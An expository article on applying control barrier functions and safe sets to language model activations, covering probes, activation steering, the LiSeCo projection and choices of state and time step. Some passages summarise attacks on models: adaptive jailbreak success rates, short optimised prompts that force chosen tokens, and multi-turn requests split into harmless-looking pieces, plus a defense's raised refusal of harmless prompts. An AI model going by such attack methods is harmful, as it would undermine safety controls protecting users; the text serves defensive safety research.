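# Control-theoretic safe sets in the activation space of language models

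## What is a safe set, and why look for one inside a language model?

In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with regulating machines and processes, a safe set is the set of states that a system must not leave. Engineers use safe sets to keep cars in their lanes and drones off the ground. They describe the permitted states mathematically, then design a controller that corrects the machine when it is about to leave them. Since 2024, a small body of research has applied the same idea to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Here the system is the model as it writes, and its state is a long list of numbers that it computes before producing each word. Some of those lists tend to come before toxic or dangerous text. Researchers try to learn which ones, draw a boundary between them and the rest, and steer the state back when it crosses that boundary.

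### From prompt to token

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) explains the process to control engineers. An embedding map turns each token of the prompt into a vector that also encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention step that mixes information between positions and a feedforward step that transforms each vector on its own. Both steps add their result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, so a token's vector changes by increments from layer to layer. The vector at a given layer is called the token's hidden state, or activation.

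After the last layer, an output map converts the hidden state at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A decoding rule then draws one token. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling draws only from the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, both k = 2 and p = 0.9 exclude the third token. The model appends the drawn token to the text and runs again, until it draws a token that marks the end.

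A language model computes its hidden states and next-token probabilities deterministically from the text so far. The only random step is sampling the next token, but that token then affects every hidden state that follows.

### Probes and the linear representation hypothesis

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from a hidden state. To build one, a researcher runs the model on labeled texts (toxic or not, say), stores the hidden states from one layer and fits the classifier to those states and their labels. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score w·h + c, where h is the hidden state, w is a learned vector and c is a learned constant. The two classes meet at a flat border where the score is zero, and each class occupies a half-space, meaning all the points on one side of that border.

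Linear probes work surprisingly often. In an example from *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), a linear function of the hidden state predicts the log-odds that the model will answer in French. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites a 2023 result by Marks and Tegmark in which a linear probe distinguished true statements from false ones across many topics.

Findings like these support the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks encode concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a formal version, in which a hidden state is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present: h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. If this were exactly right, we could read a concept by measuring how far h extends along the concept's direction, and change it by adding or subtracting a vector.

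The linear representation hypothesis is not exactly right. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, and the numbers they use for addition in a spiral. The weak version is hard to refute because it claims so little, so it gives little assurance that any particular concept is linear. The result also depends heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. In one experiment described in the survey, probes on a model trained to play the board game Othello were only 62–75% accurate at distinguishing black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at distinguishing "my" pieces from "yours".

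Being able to measure a concept with a probe doesn't guarantee that adding a vector will change it. Theorists have proved a link between the two, but Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs cover only the last layer, while most interventions happen in the middle of the network. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also notes that directions can drift between layers or languages and are rarely exactly perpendicular, so a push along one concept tends to disturb others. Toxicity may well be linear enough for a probe to be useful, but that needs checking for each model and layer.

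### Pushing in a fixed direction

Activation steering changes a model's hidden states during generation without changing its weights. The most common method, activation addition, computes a vector r by taking the average hidden state over safe examples and subtracting the average over unsafe ones. It then replaces each hidden state h with h + αr, where α sets the strength. Another method, directional ablation, removes the component of h along a chosen direction r, which gives h − r(r·h)/(r·r).

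Some theory supports the first recipe. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) proves that, of all affine maps (a linear map plus a shift) that bring the two averages together, adding the difference of means changes the hidden states least in squared error. That map shifts only the states of texts that carry the unwanted concept, but everyday use of the method applies the shift whether or not a text carries the concept. The paper also warns against deleting the concept in the case of toxicity, because a model that has lost it may no longer distinguish toxic text from harmless text and could end up producing more toxic text.

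A push of fixed size can move a hidden state that is already safe, or move an unsafe one too little to make it safe. Suppose a state is safe when its probe score is zero or above, and the method always adds 2 to the score. A state at −1 moves to +1 and becomes safe. A state at +5 moves to +7, although it needed no change, and a state at −3 moves to −1 and is still unsafe. Cheng and Amo Alonso's main criticism of activation addition, in *LiSeCo* (2024), is that it applies a fixed push without checking whether the goal has already been met. They reserve the word "control" for methods guaranteed to bring the hidden state into a specified region, and call the rest steering.

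In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested directional ablation and activation addition on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Directional ablation cut the success rate of an adaptive attack, one adjusted to the defended model, from 70% to 32%. It also cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 74.2% to 49.5%, and raised the refusal rate on the harmless prompts of a test called XSTest from 28.0% to 43.2%. Activation addition barely changed GSM8K accuracy, but it only reduced the average success rate of nine standard attacks from 19.5% to 19.0%. Both methods were baselines for a competing method, so more careful tuning might improve their results. Applying the same fixed interventions only to states flagged by a learned classifier still gave much worse results than a correction whose direction and size depended on the state.

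### States, inputs and invariance

Control engineers have long had a way to compute such corrections. They describe a system by its state, the numbers that describe it at a given moment, and its input, the numbers that a controller can choose. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a car on a race track as its running example. The car's state is five numbers, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate. Its input is a forward or backward acceleration of at most 1 m/s² and an angular acceleration. Equations called the dynamics give the state's rate of change for any state and input.

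The designer first specifies which states are acceptable in themselves, such as every position inside the track boundaries. A safe set usually has to be smaller. Suppose the car is half a metre from a wall and heading straight for it at 1.5 m/s. Its position is still acceptable, but if its brakes can slow it by at most 1 m/s², it needs 1.5²/2 = 1.125 metres to stop, so it will crash unless it can swerve. A safe set must therefore contain only acceptable states, and from each of them some choice of inputs must keep the system inside the set from then on. When Wang and colleagues computed the largest such set for their track, it shrank away from the boundaries as speed increased.

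Once a controller is chosen, we need to prove that the set is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set never leaves it. Checking every possible trajectory is infeasible, but barrier functions let us check individual states instead.

### The barrier condition

A barrier function b assigns a number to every state, and the number is zero or positive exactly on the safe set. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), a standard introduction, traces the mathematics to the 1940s, when Nagumo showed that a set is invariant exactly when b does not decrease at any point on its boundary, provided b has a nonzero slope there. This condition applies only at the boundary, so it doesn't specify how a controller should act as the state approaches it. Some later versions required that b never decrease anywhere in the set, which is far too strict. If b were a car's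 distance from a wall, a car five metres away could never move closer.

The modern control barrier function, or CBF, sits between the two. It allows b to fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. In continuous time, some available input must always achieve

rate of change of b ≥ −α · b

where α is a positive constant. (The general theory allows any increasing function of b that is zero at zero.) At the boundary b is zero, and Nagumo's condition reappears. Inside, b can shrink no faster than exponential decay, and an exponentially decaying quantity never reaches zero.

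A cart moves along a straight track and must not cross a line at the 10-metre mark. The state is its position x, the input is its velocity u, and b = 10 − x. Driving forward at u makes b fall at the rate u, so the condition is u ≤ α(10 − x). With α = 0.5 per second, the cart may do 3 m/s at x = 4 but only 1 m/s at x = 8, and at the line it may not move forward at all. An operator who holds the throttle at 2 m/s is unaffected until x = 6, where the limit is exactly 2. After that the limit slows the cart, and the remaining distance falls from 4 metres to about 2.4 after one second and 1.5 after two, but never reaches zero. If a disturbance pushes the cart to x = 11, then b = −1 and the condition requires u ≤ −0.5, so the cart has to back up. Ames and colleagues stress this return to safety because disturbances do push real systems out of their safe sets.

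Text comes in discrete tokens, and for systems that move in steps the condition reads

b at the next step ≥ (1 − γ) · b now

with γ above 0 and at most 1. Let the cart start at x = 2, so that b = 8, and set γ = 0.25. After one step b must be at least 6, then 4.5, then 3.375, and after k steps at least 8 × 0.75ᵏ, which is always positive. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes γ as the setting for how aggressively the system may approach the boundary. At γ = 1 the cart may jump all eight metres to the line in one go, since the condition then says only that b must not be negative at the next step.

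The continuous version can't always replace the stepwise one. At x = 4 it permits 3 m/s, which is fine if the controller keeps revising the speed. If the controller holds that speed for three seconds, the cart reaches x = 13. For a system under continuous control, the conversion between the two versions is exact. Over a time Δt, b keeps at least a fraction e^(−αΔt) of its value, so α = 0.5 over one second corresponds to a γ of about 0.39.

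### The smallest correction that works

A CBF says which inputs are acceptable at each moment. A safety filter uses this to supervise some other controller, which may have been built with no thought of safety at all. It lets the proposed input u₀ through if it meets the condition, and otherwise substitutes the nearest input that does. For a system whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f is the drift of the system left to itself and g describes how the input acts on it, the filter solves this problem at every moment:

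minimise ‖u − u₀‖² over all inputs u

subject to ∇b(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α · b(x)

The symbol ∇b is the gradient of b, the direction in state space in which b rises fastest, and the left side of the constraint is the rate of change of b. Because the objective is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear in u, this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. With a single constraint and no limits on u, a formula gives the solution. The filter keeps u₀ if it satisfies the constraint, and otherwise moves it in the direction that raises b until the two sides of the constraint are equal. For the cart at x = 8 with the throttle at u₀ = 2, the constraint is −u ≥ −1, so the filter returns u = 1. At x = 4, it leaves the throttle at 2. The stepwise condition gives a similar problem, though Wang and colleagues note that it is generally no longer a quadratic program and is harder to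 solve.

The filter appeals for language models mainly because it acts only when something is wrong, and the size of its correction depends on how serious the problem is. Activation addition, by contrast, applies a fixed push.

### What changes when the system is a language model

A filter of this kind needs a state that can move by small amounts and a function b with a gradient. Text has neither, since there is no halfway point between two words. Hidden states are vectors, so they can move by small amounts, and a linear probe on them gives b(h) = w·h + c, whose gradient is w, with the sign chosen so that safe states score above zero. Working with hidden states also has practical advantages. Checking finished text with a separate classifier means running a second model, which can flag a bad answer without showing how to repair it. As Chen, As and Krause (2025) point out in *Learning Safety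 Constraints for Large Language Models*, a correction to the hidden state comes before the next token reaches the user. It also requires no retraining.

The knowledge that a roboticist starts with does not carry over so easily. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies barrier functions to a simulated robot arm. The simulator supplied the position of every obstacle, b was the distance to the obstacle minus a margin, and the gripper's next position could be calculated from its current position and commanded velocity. Even with all this information, the arm avoided collisions in only 82.8% of episodes. The barrier was applied to the predicted positions of an ellipsoid that approximated the gripper.

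Nobody has a formula for the distance from a hidden state to toxicity, so the unsafe region has to be learned from labelled examples, and the labels are crude. Tran and colleagues had one label per response, safe or unsafe, and applied it to the hidden state of every token in that response. If a harmful answer opens with a polite phrase, the hidden states of that phrase are also labelled unsafe. The learned boundary is therefore an estimate, and proving that the system never crosses it does not prove that the system avoids the true unsafe region. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the learned barrier captures the intended property, and that it applies to hidden states, not the text itself.

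The dynamics are difficult for a different reason. Anyone with the weights can compute a transformer's next step exactly, but the next hidden state depends on a token the model has not yet sampled and on all the text before it. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) handles this by adding a random disturbance to the equations and dropping the growing memory of earlier tokens, so that the state keeps a fixed size. Control theorists know how to state how much simplifications like these weaken a safety guarantee. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) studies barriers built in a learned, compressed version of a system's state. The guarantee holds for the real system only on an enlarged set, where b may fall below zero by as much as L·m/γ. Here m bounds the error of the compressed model's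 one-step predictions, and L bounds how steeply b can change. With L = 1, m = 0.1 and γ = 0.25, b may fall to −0.4, and all the states in the enlarged set must be safe as well. Applying this result to a language model would first require a reliable bound m.

Wang and colleagues remark that building a controller from a CBF is straightforward and that finding a CBF is the hard part. The difference in difficulty is even greater with hidden states. The quadratic program takes a few lines of code, while nearly all the uncertainty is in b and the equations of motion.

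### The work since 2024

*When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), traces the links between control and artificial intelligence to the cybernetics of the 1940s and dates the rapid convergence with language models from 2023. Safe sets for hidden states followed in May 2024, when Cheng and Amo Alonso published the first version of LiSeCo, which keeps hidden states on the permitted side of linear probes. In May 2025, Chen and colleagues replaced the single boundary with a safety polytope, a region bounded by several linear inequalities. That September, the latent-reachability paper tried to predict trouble several tokens ahead. In 2026, Tran and colleagues introduced barriers made of small neural networks, and in July *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) returned to the polytope. Two more papers appeared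 in October. *DNAlign* (2026) adds control signals to the model's internal states during generation. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) prove that an idealised transformer keeps a set distance from the boundary, but state that the proof does not extend to deployed models.

The experiments used models that are small by the standards of late 2026. Chen and colleagues tested three open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Llama2-7B and Ministral-8B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. Tran and colleagues tested the same three plus Gemma-2-9B, and list scaling to frontier models as future work.

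## What counts as the state, the time step and the control input?

In a language model, there are several candidates each for the state, the time step and the control input. The state could be the text, the numbers the model has stored about the text, or the hidden state of a single token. A time step could be one token, one layer or one turn of a conversation. The choice matters because a proof of forward invariance shows that if the current state is in the set, the next state will be too. This requires the current state to contain everything from the past that affects the next state.

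This requirement, called the Markov property, means that once we know the current state and input, also knowing the history would not improve our prediction of the next state. A car's position alone lacks the property, because two cars at the same spot but at different speeds will soon be in different places. A random system can still have the property. In snakes and ladders, the next square is uncertain, but its probabilities depend only on the current square.

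### The text so far

The most literal choice of state is the text so far. An unmodified model's next-token probabilities depend only on the tokens in that text, so this state has the Markov property, although sampling makes the next state random.

Before anyone put barriers on hidden states, control theorists studied what a user can make a model write. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) took the last C tokens as the state, where C is the number of tokens the model can read at once (its context window). The user and the model take turns adding one token, and at each step the oldest token drops out. The last ℓ tokens are controllable if the user can bring them to any desired wording from any starting text.

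Soatto and colleagues prove one necessary and one sufficient condition for this. The necessary condition is that changing the earlier text, with the last ℓ − 2 tokens held fixed, can make the model produce every token in its vocabulary. The sufficient condition is that changing one particular token, with all the others held fixed, produces every possible next token exactly once. This second condition is demanding, because swapping a single token would have to give 30,000 different next tokens in a model with a vocabulary of that size. To conclude that chatbots are controllable, Soatto and colleagues move from sentences to meanings, which they define as groups of sentences that a classifier treats as equivalent. They then postulate that a well-trained model maps meanings to meanings almost one to one. They did not test this postulate, and they call it the most fragile part of their analysis.

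Their results cover only text that a person might plausibly have written. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) dropped that restriction in *What's the Magic Word?*, which matters for safety because attack prompts are often gibberish. In their model, the state is the whole token sequence. At each step, the control input is either a token, which is added to the sequence, or nothing, in which case the language model adds the next token.

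They then tested Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B to measure how often a prompt of at most ten tokens, placed before a short Wikipedia passage, could make a chosen token the most likely next token. A search algorithm found a working prompt over 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time when it was among the model's 75 most likely tokens. For targets drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, from most to least likely, the rate for Falcon-7B was 46%. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. These figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed prompts that work. They apply to a single output token, not a whole reply.

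Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit for one attention layer. Run the layer on the passage alone, and let p be the length of the part of its output, at some position, that is perpendicular to the output we want. A prompt of k tokens cannot produce the desired output if

p > k · γ

where γ depends on the passage, the layer's weights and the largest allowed size of the prompt's vectors. (It has nothing to do with the γ of the barrier condition.) With p = 6 and γ = 1.5, no prompt of three tokens can work, since 3 × 1.5 is only 4.5. At four tokens the theorem no longer rules anything out. It also does not cover the rest of the transformer, and extending it to many layers is still an open problem in the paper.

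If the state is the text, the safe set is a set of texts, and staying in it means that the reply is still acceptable after every token, which is very close to what a reader cares about. But text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, so a controller has to add tokens or change the probabilities for the next token. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* reports that Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) change the probabilities, using a barrier function.

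### The key-value cache

*Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a continuous-valued state that still has the Markov property. The state consists mostly of the key-value cache, which language models keep to save computation.

At each layer, the attention step turns every token's vector into three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and a softmax converts the match scores into weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the values. Tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so a token's key and value never change once computed, and the model stores them in a cache.

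Nothing else from the past enters the next step. If Kₜ is the cache and oₜ is the vector that goes into the output map, then

yₜ is a sample from softmax(W · oₜ)

(Kₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = f(Kₜ, yₜ)

The sampled token yₜ acts as a random disturbance. Given yₜ, the next state is deterministic. Kong and colleagues call oₜ the logits, but *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) more accurately calls it the "pre-logit", because W has not yet been applied to it.

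Using the key-value cache as the state makes the state very large. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Llama-3.1-8B as having 32 layers, each with 8 keys and 8 values per token, each 128 numbers long. Every token therefore adds 2 × 128 × 8 × 32 = 65,536 numbers to the cache. After 1,000 tokens the state has over 65 million numbers, while the hidden state of one token at one layer has 4,096. A barrier function on the cache would also have to accept a longer input at every step. Kong and colleagues suggest compressing the cache into a single vector with an attention-style average, but they used only oₜ in their experiments. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), which extends their method, keeps the symbol for the cache but describes it only as a "hidden representation", so readers could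 easily mistake the growing cache for a vector of fixed size.

The equations of Kong and colleagues allow inputs to both parts of the state. No layer comes after oₜ to turn an edit into keys and values, so an edit there can affect the future only through the choice of the next token. An edit at a middle layer also changes the keys and values in the layers above it, and those stay in the cache. The text alone is then no longer enough to serve as the state, because the same text leaves a different cache when it is written with steering than without. To predict what the model will do next, we would also need to know what the controller did.

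Kong and colleagues train a small network to predict the eventual reward of a reply and push the state towards higher predictions, but they don't define a safe set. Staying inside a safe set of caches would mean that the model's whole stored memory of the conversation remains acceptable at every token, and nobody has much idea what such a set looks like.

### The hidden state of the latest token

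Most work on safe sets uses only the hidden state of the latest token at one chosen layer as the state. Its size is fixed, and staying in the set means that each new token's hidden state at that layer gets a safe score. Tran and colleagues, for instance, treat the hidden state as a function of the prefix, which generation updates. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* uses layer 20 and calls its version a "partially observable abstraction", meaning that the controller observes only part of the true state.

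Suppose a model reads two prompts, one about soap and one about nerve gas, and both end with "The next section lists the". Let the hidden state be a single number that is safe at zero or above. The numbers in this example are invented. At the final "the", the model is mostly processing grammar, and attention gives the topic word a weight of about 0.003. The topic word's cached value is 1 for soap and −2 for nerve gas, so the two hidden states differ by about 0.01, say 1.00 for soap and 0.99 for nerve gas.

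Now let the model write "ingredients" in both cases. To continue, it has to know what the ingredients are for, so attention puts a weight of 0.9 on the topic word and 0.1 on "the", whose cached value is 1 in both prompts. The word "ingredients" contributes 0.2 of its own. The next hidden states are

soap: 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.2

nerve gas: 0.2 + 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 1 = −1.5

The two trajectories had almost the same hidden state and received the same new token, but one stayed in the safe set and the other left it because their caches differed. A barrier condition computed only from the hidden state cannot be used to predict this.

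Sun and colleagues found evidence that real caches matter in this way. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the role of a terse emergency-room nurse and asked it about a dead sourdough starter. While it answered, they overwrote the cache in layers 9 to 20 with the cache from a run in which the model played an anxious coding student. The model began to talk like the student, using 15.5 of the student's characteristic phrases per 100 words. Because the transplanted cache also contained the student's earlier words, they ran a control in which both runs processed the same generated tokens and only the role descriptions differed. The transplant still shifted the hidden state at layer 28 towards the student's. The experiment covered one pair of roles and one question, with ten samples per setting.

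Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove a more general result in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. Even if a steering vector makes one prompt's hidden state exactly equal to another's, the two states almost surely differ again at the next token.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove a result that seems to suggest the opposite. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, they show that two different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token. They also compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike. So in principle the last hidden state identifies the entire text, and therefore the cache. In the example, the difference of 0.01 is enough to distinguish the text about soap from the text about nerve gas.

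I don't think this rescues the hidden state for control purposes, for two reasons.

A function that predicts the next state from the current one would have to jump from 1.2 to −1.5 when its input changes by 0.01, a slope of 270, so a tiny error in the hidden state would ruin the prediction. Recovering the text from the last hidden state alone is also an unsolved practical problem. The algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues recovers prompts exactly, but it needs the hidden states of all the tokens. The theorem also covers only states that come from real prompts, and a controller produces states that don't. Mishra and colleagues prove that after the usual kind of steering, which adds one fixed vector at every position, the hidden state almost surely matches no prompt. What happens next then depends on the actual cache.

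Hidden states also don't retain a push the way a cart's position does. A cart shoved forward by a metre is still a metre further on at the next step. A model computes each token's hidden state afresh, starting from that token's embedding, so a push to one token's state can affect the next one only through the cache and the choice of words. In 15 runs, Sun and colleagues used an adaptive controller to push the hidden state towards a target at layer 24 or 28. Over the next forward pass, the state moved back by 98–100% of the push, almost directly away from the target, and the pushes never accumulated. They did not test earlier layers, where more of the network could store the effect.

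### What greedy decoding removes

Under greedy decoding, the model always outputs the most likely next token. Bhargava and colleagues assume greedy decoding so that they can analyse reachable outputs without probabilities, and *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* assumes it so that each prompt leads to exactly one continuation. A prompt then either leads to harmful text or does not. With sampling, it leads to harmful text with some probability, and a designer has to decide how small that probability should be.

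The drawback is that the analysis covers only the greedy path. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.67 at each of ten steps. A model that samples will follow the greedy path through all ten with probability 0.67¹⁰, or about 2%. The other 98% of replies may be just as safe, but we can't learn that from the greedy path alone.

Greedy decoding also doesn't fix the omission of the cache from the state. In the soap example, both prompts led to the same next token without any sampling, and the hidden states still diverged. The reachability paper writes its dynamics as zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ), where z is the hidden state. Because the next hidden state also depends on the cache, this equation is an approximation even when decoding is deterministic.

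### Layers as time steps

In LiSeCo, Cheng and Amo Alonso instead treat the layer number as time, so a trajectory is the path of one token's representation from the first layer to the last. Sampling happens only after the last layer, so nothing on this path is random. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change during the pass and can count as part of each layer's function, so the hidden state after one layer determines the hidden state after the next. The control input is a vector added after each of the chosen layers.

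Layers resemble ordinary physical dynamics more closely than tokens do. Because layers add to the vector they receive, a push at one layer carries over to the next, although later layers may amplify or counteract it. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues explain that such a network looks like the Euler method, a standard way of solving a differential equation in small steps:

z(k+1) = z(k) + w(k) · Σ(W(k) · z(k))

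Here z(k) is the state at layer k, W(k) holds the weights, Σ is a fixed nonlinear function and w(k) acts as the step size. For suitable weights fixed in advance, the gap between the network and the differential equation shrinks to zero as the number of layers grows and the steps get smaller. A real model has a limited number of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B), so a barrier condition for continuous time would hold only approximately. In this picture the weights are the control input, and training the network sets them. After training, the weights no longer respond to the state, whereas LiSeCo computes its vectors while the model runs.

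In LiSeCo, every layer has its own probe and its own allowed region, so staying in the set means meeting the constraint at each chosen layer during one forward pass. Each new token starts a new trajectory, so meeting the constraints for one token does not guarantee meeting them for the next.

### Turns as time steps

Some attacks spread a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless alone. For these, the natural time step is a turn of the conversation. The full transcript, together with the model's weights and settings, has the Markov property for the model's reply, but it grows with every turn. A barrier on a dialogue therefore needs a fixed-size summary, such as a vector that a small network updates after each turn. Like the last hidden state, this summary can omit details that matter later.

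Each turn is uncertain because the model samples a whole reply, perhaps hundreds of tokens long, and the user then writes whatever they like. Soatto and colleagues treat the user as an adversary who tries to bring the chatbot to a toxic state in as few turns as possible. The designer also has an input, such as a hidden reminder to "be nice", and tries to delay the toxic state while changing the meaning of the replies as little as possible. The researchers mention barrier methods as one way to do this, but warn that the full optimisation problem is probably intractable for current models unless one simplifies the dynamics.

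When each time step is a full turn, staying in the set means that the conversation is acceptable at the end of every turn. Checking once per turn can detect a slow drift that isn't visible in any single token, but it can miss a dangerous paragraph within a reply if the state at the end of the turn counts as safe.

The table compares the choices. Miyaoka and Inoue's method appears as later papers describe it.

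| Method | State | Time step | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soatto and colleagues | Last C tokens | Token or turn | User's tokens, and optionally a prompt from the designer |
| Bhargava and colleagues | All tokens so far | Token | A token, or nothing |
| Miyaoka and Inoue | Text so far | Token | Change to the next-token probabilities |
| Kong and colleagues | Key-value cache and last-layer output | Token | Added vector, in practice only at the last layer |
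| Chen and colleagues | Hidden state at one layer | Token | Replacement of an unsafe hidden state by a nearby safe one |
| *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* | Hidden state of the latest token at layer 20 | Token | Added vector of limited length |
| Tran and colleagues | Hidden state at one layer | Token | Change from the previous token's hidden state |
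| Cheng and Amo Alonso | Hidden state during one forward pass | Layer | Vector added after chosen layers |
| Rodríguez Abella and colleagues | Hidden state during one forward pass | Layer | The network's weights |
| Barrier on a dialogue | Fixed-size summary of the conversation | Turn | Change to a message or reply |

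## How does the smallest correction across one linear boundary work?

When a layer's probe places a token's hidden state on the wrong side of its boundary, LiSeCo (Linear Semantic Control) adds the shortest vector that brings the state back. *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso, 2024) presented the first version, and Cheng and Amo Alonso extended it in 2026.

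### The full problem and the one LiSeCo solves

The probe at layer t computes a score Wₜ·xₜ from the hidden state xₜ, and an increasing function ν turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. With the usual logistic function, ν(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), this number is the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is toxic. High scores are therefore bad here, whereas high values of a barrier function are good. The designer chooses a permitted range from α_min to α_max, such as 0 to 0.1. The full problem is to find corrections θ₁, …, θ_T that

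minimise ‖θ₁‖² + ‖θ₂‖² + … + ‖θ_T‖²

subject to α_min ≤ ν(Wₜ · (xₜ + θₜ)) ≤ α_max at every layer t

where xₜ₊₁ is what the next layer computes from xₜ + θₜ

The sum of squares is a proxy for text quality, on the assumption that a model whose hidden states barely change will write much as it did before. The last line links the layers, because a correction at one layer changes every later state.

Cheng and Amo Alonso solve a separate problem at each layer, minimising ‖θₜ‖² subject to that layer's range. The textbook approach is dynamic programming, which finds the best correction for the last layer first and then works backwards. They don't use it because a transformer's layers are so nonlinear that no formula gives the best corrections and no search is guaranteed to find them. Working backwards through the network for every token would also slow generation.

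With this simplification, LiSeCo still keeps every chosen layer in range, because it computes each correction from the state that reaches that layer, including the effects of earlier corrections. But the corrections may add up to more than necessary. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that must be at most 2 at layer 1 and at most 3 at layer 2, and that layer 2 triples its input. The state starts at 2, which is allowed, so a layer-by-layer method does nothing at layer 1. Layer 2 then produces 6, which needs a correction of −3, with a squared size of 9. Subtracting 0.9 at layer 1 would have been better. Layer 2 would then produce 3.3 and need a correction of only −0.3, and the squares of the two corrections would total 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9.

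Interventions on real models may waste effort in a similar way. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) uses a small linear approximation of GPT-2-large to calculate the least effort, summed over layers, needed to shift a concept by a chosen amount. Pushing only at the last layer often took about ten times that effort, and pushing equally at every layer also took more than the minimum. The experiment set a target for the output, not a constraint at each layer, so it doesn't measure how much effort LiSeCo itself wastes.

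*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) returns to planning across layers. It approximates each layer by a linear map and applies the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control method for linear systems. The preparation needs a lot of graphics memory, and the results are sensitive to how the designer weights the goals. The regulator balances the size of the correction against the distance from a target, so unlike LiSeCo, it doesn't impose a hard limit.

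### Deriving the correction

Because ν is increasing, keeping the probability at or below α_max is the same as keeping the score at or below

s_max = ν⁻¹(α_max) = ln(α_max / (1 − α_max))

So the constraint is linear in θ. Drop the layer index, and suppose the score is too high. The standard method for such problems introduces a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and forms

L = ‖θ‖² + λ · (W·(x + θ) − s_max)

At the optimum the gradient of L with respect to θ is zero, so 2θ + λW = 0, and θ = −(λ/2)W. This already shows that the best correction is parallel to W. A second condition is that either λ is zero or the constraint holds with equality. If λ were zero, θ would be zero too and the score would still be too high. So W·x + W·θ = s_max, and substituting for θ gives λ/2 = (W·x − s_max)/‖W‖². The correction is

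θ = (s_max − W·x) / ‖W‖² · W

If the score is too low, the same formula applies with s_min in place of s_max. If the score is in range, θ = 0. The objective is convex and the constraints are linear, so no other solution is better.

The correction depends on the current state, so Nosrati and colleagues classify LiSeCo as state feedback. It takes little computation, mainly a dot product and a vector addition at each layer. In the first version's tests, generation took 8–17% longer per token.

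### The correction as a projection

Let W = (3, 4) and x = (1, 1), and require a probability of at most 0.1. The score is 3 + 4 = 7, which the probe reads as a 99.9% probability of toxicity. The highest permitted score is ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.197, so the score must fall by 9.197. Since ‖W‖² = 25,

θ = (−9.197 / 25) · (3, 4) ≈ (−1.10, −1.47)

The length of this vector is 9.197/5 ≈ 1.84, and the new state is about (−0.10, −0.47). Changing only one coordinate would also work, but it would take a larger push, 3.07 for the first coordinate or 2.30 for the second.

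The permitted states form a half-space, and LiSeCo projects the hidden state x onto it by moving x to the nearest permitted point. This move is perpendicular to the boundary, so whatever x encodes in directions parallel to the boundary stays the same. Applying the correction again has no effect, because x is already on the boundary. With both a lower and an upper limit, the permitted region is the slab between two parallel planes.

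LiSeCo can be described with the barrier function b(x) = s_max − W·x. It requires only that b not be negative after the correction, which is the stepwise barrier condition with γ = 1, so the method does nothing until the state has crossed the boundary.

A stricter limit requires a longer push, but the length grows slowly. In the example, a limit of 0.01 requires a push of length 2.32, and a limit of 10⁻⁸ requires one of length 5.08.

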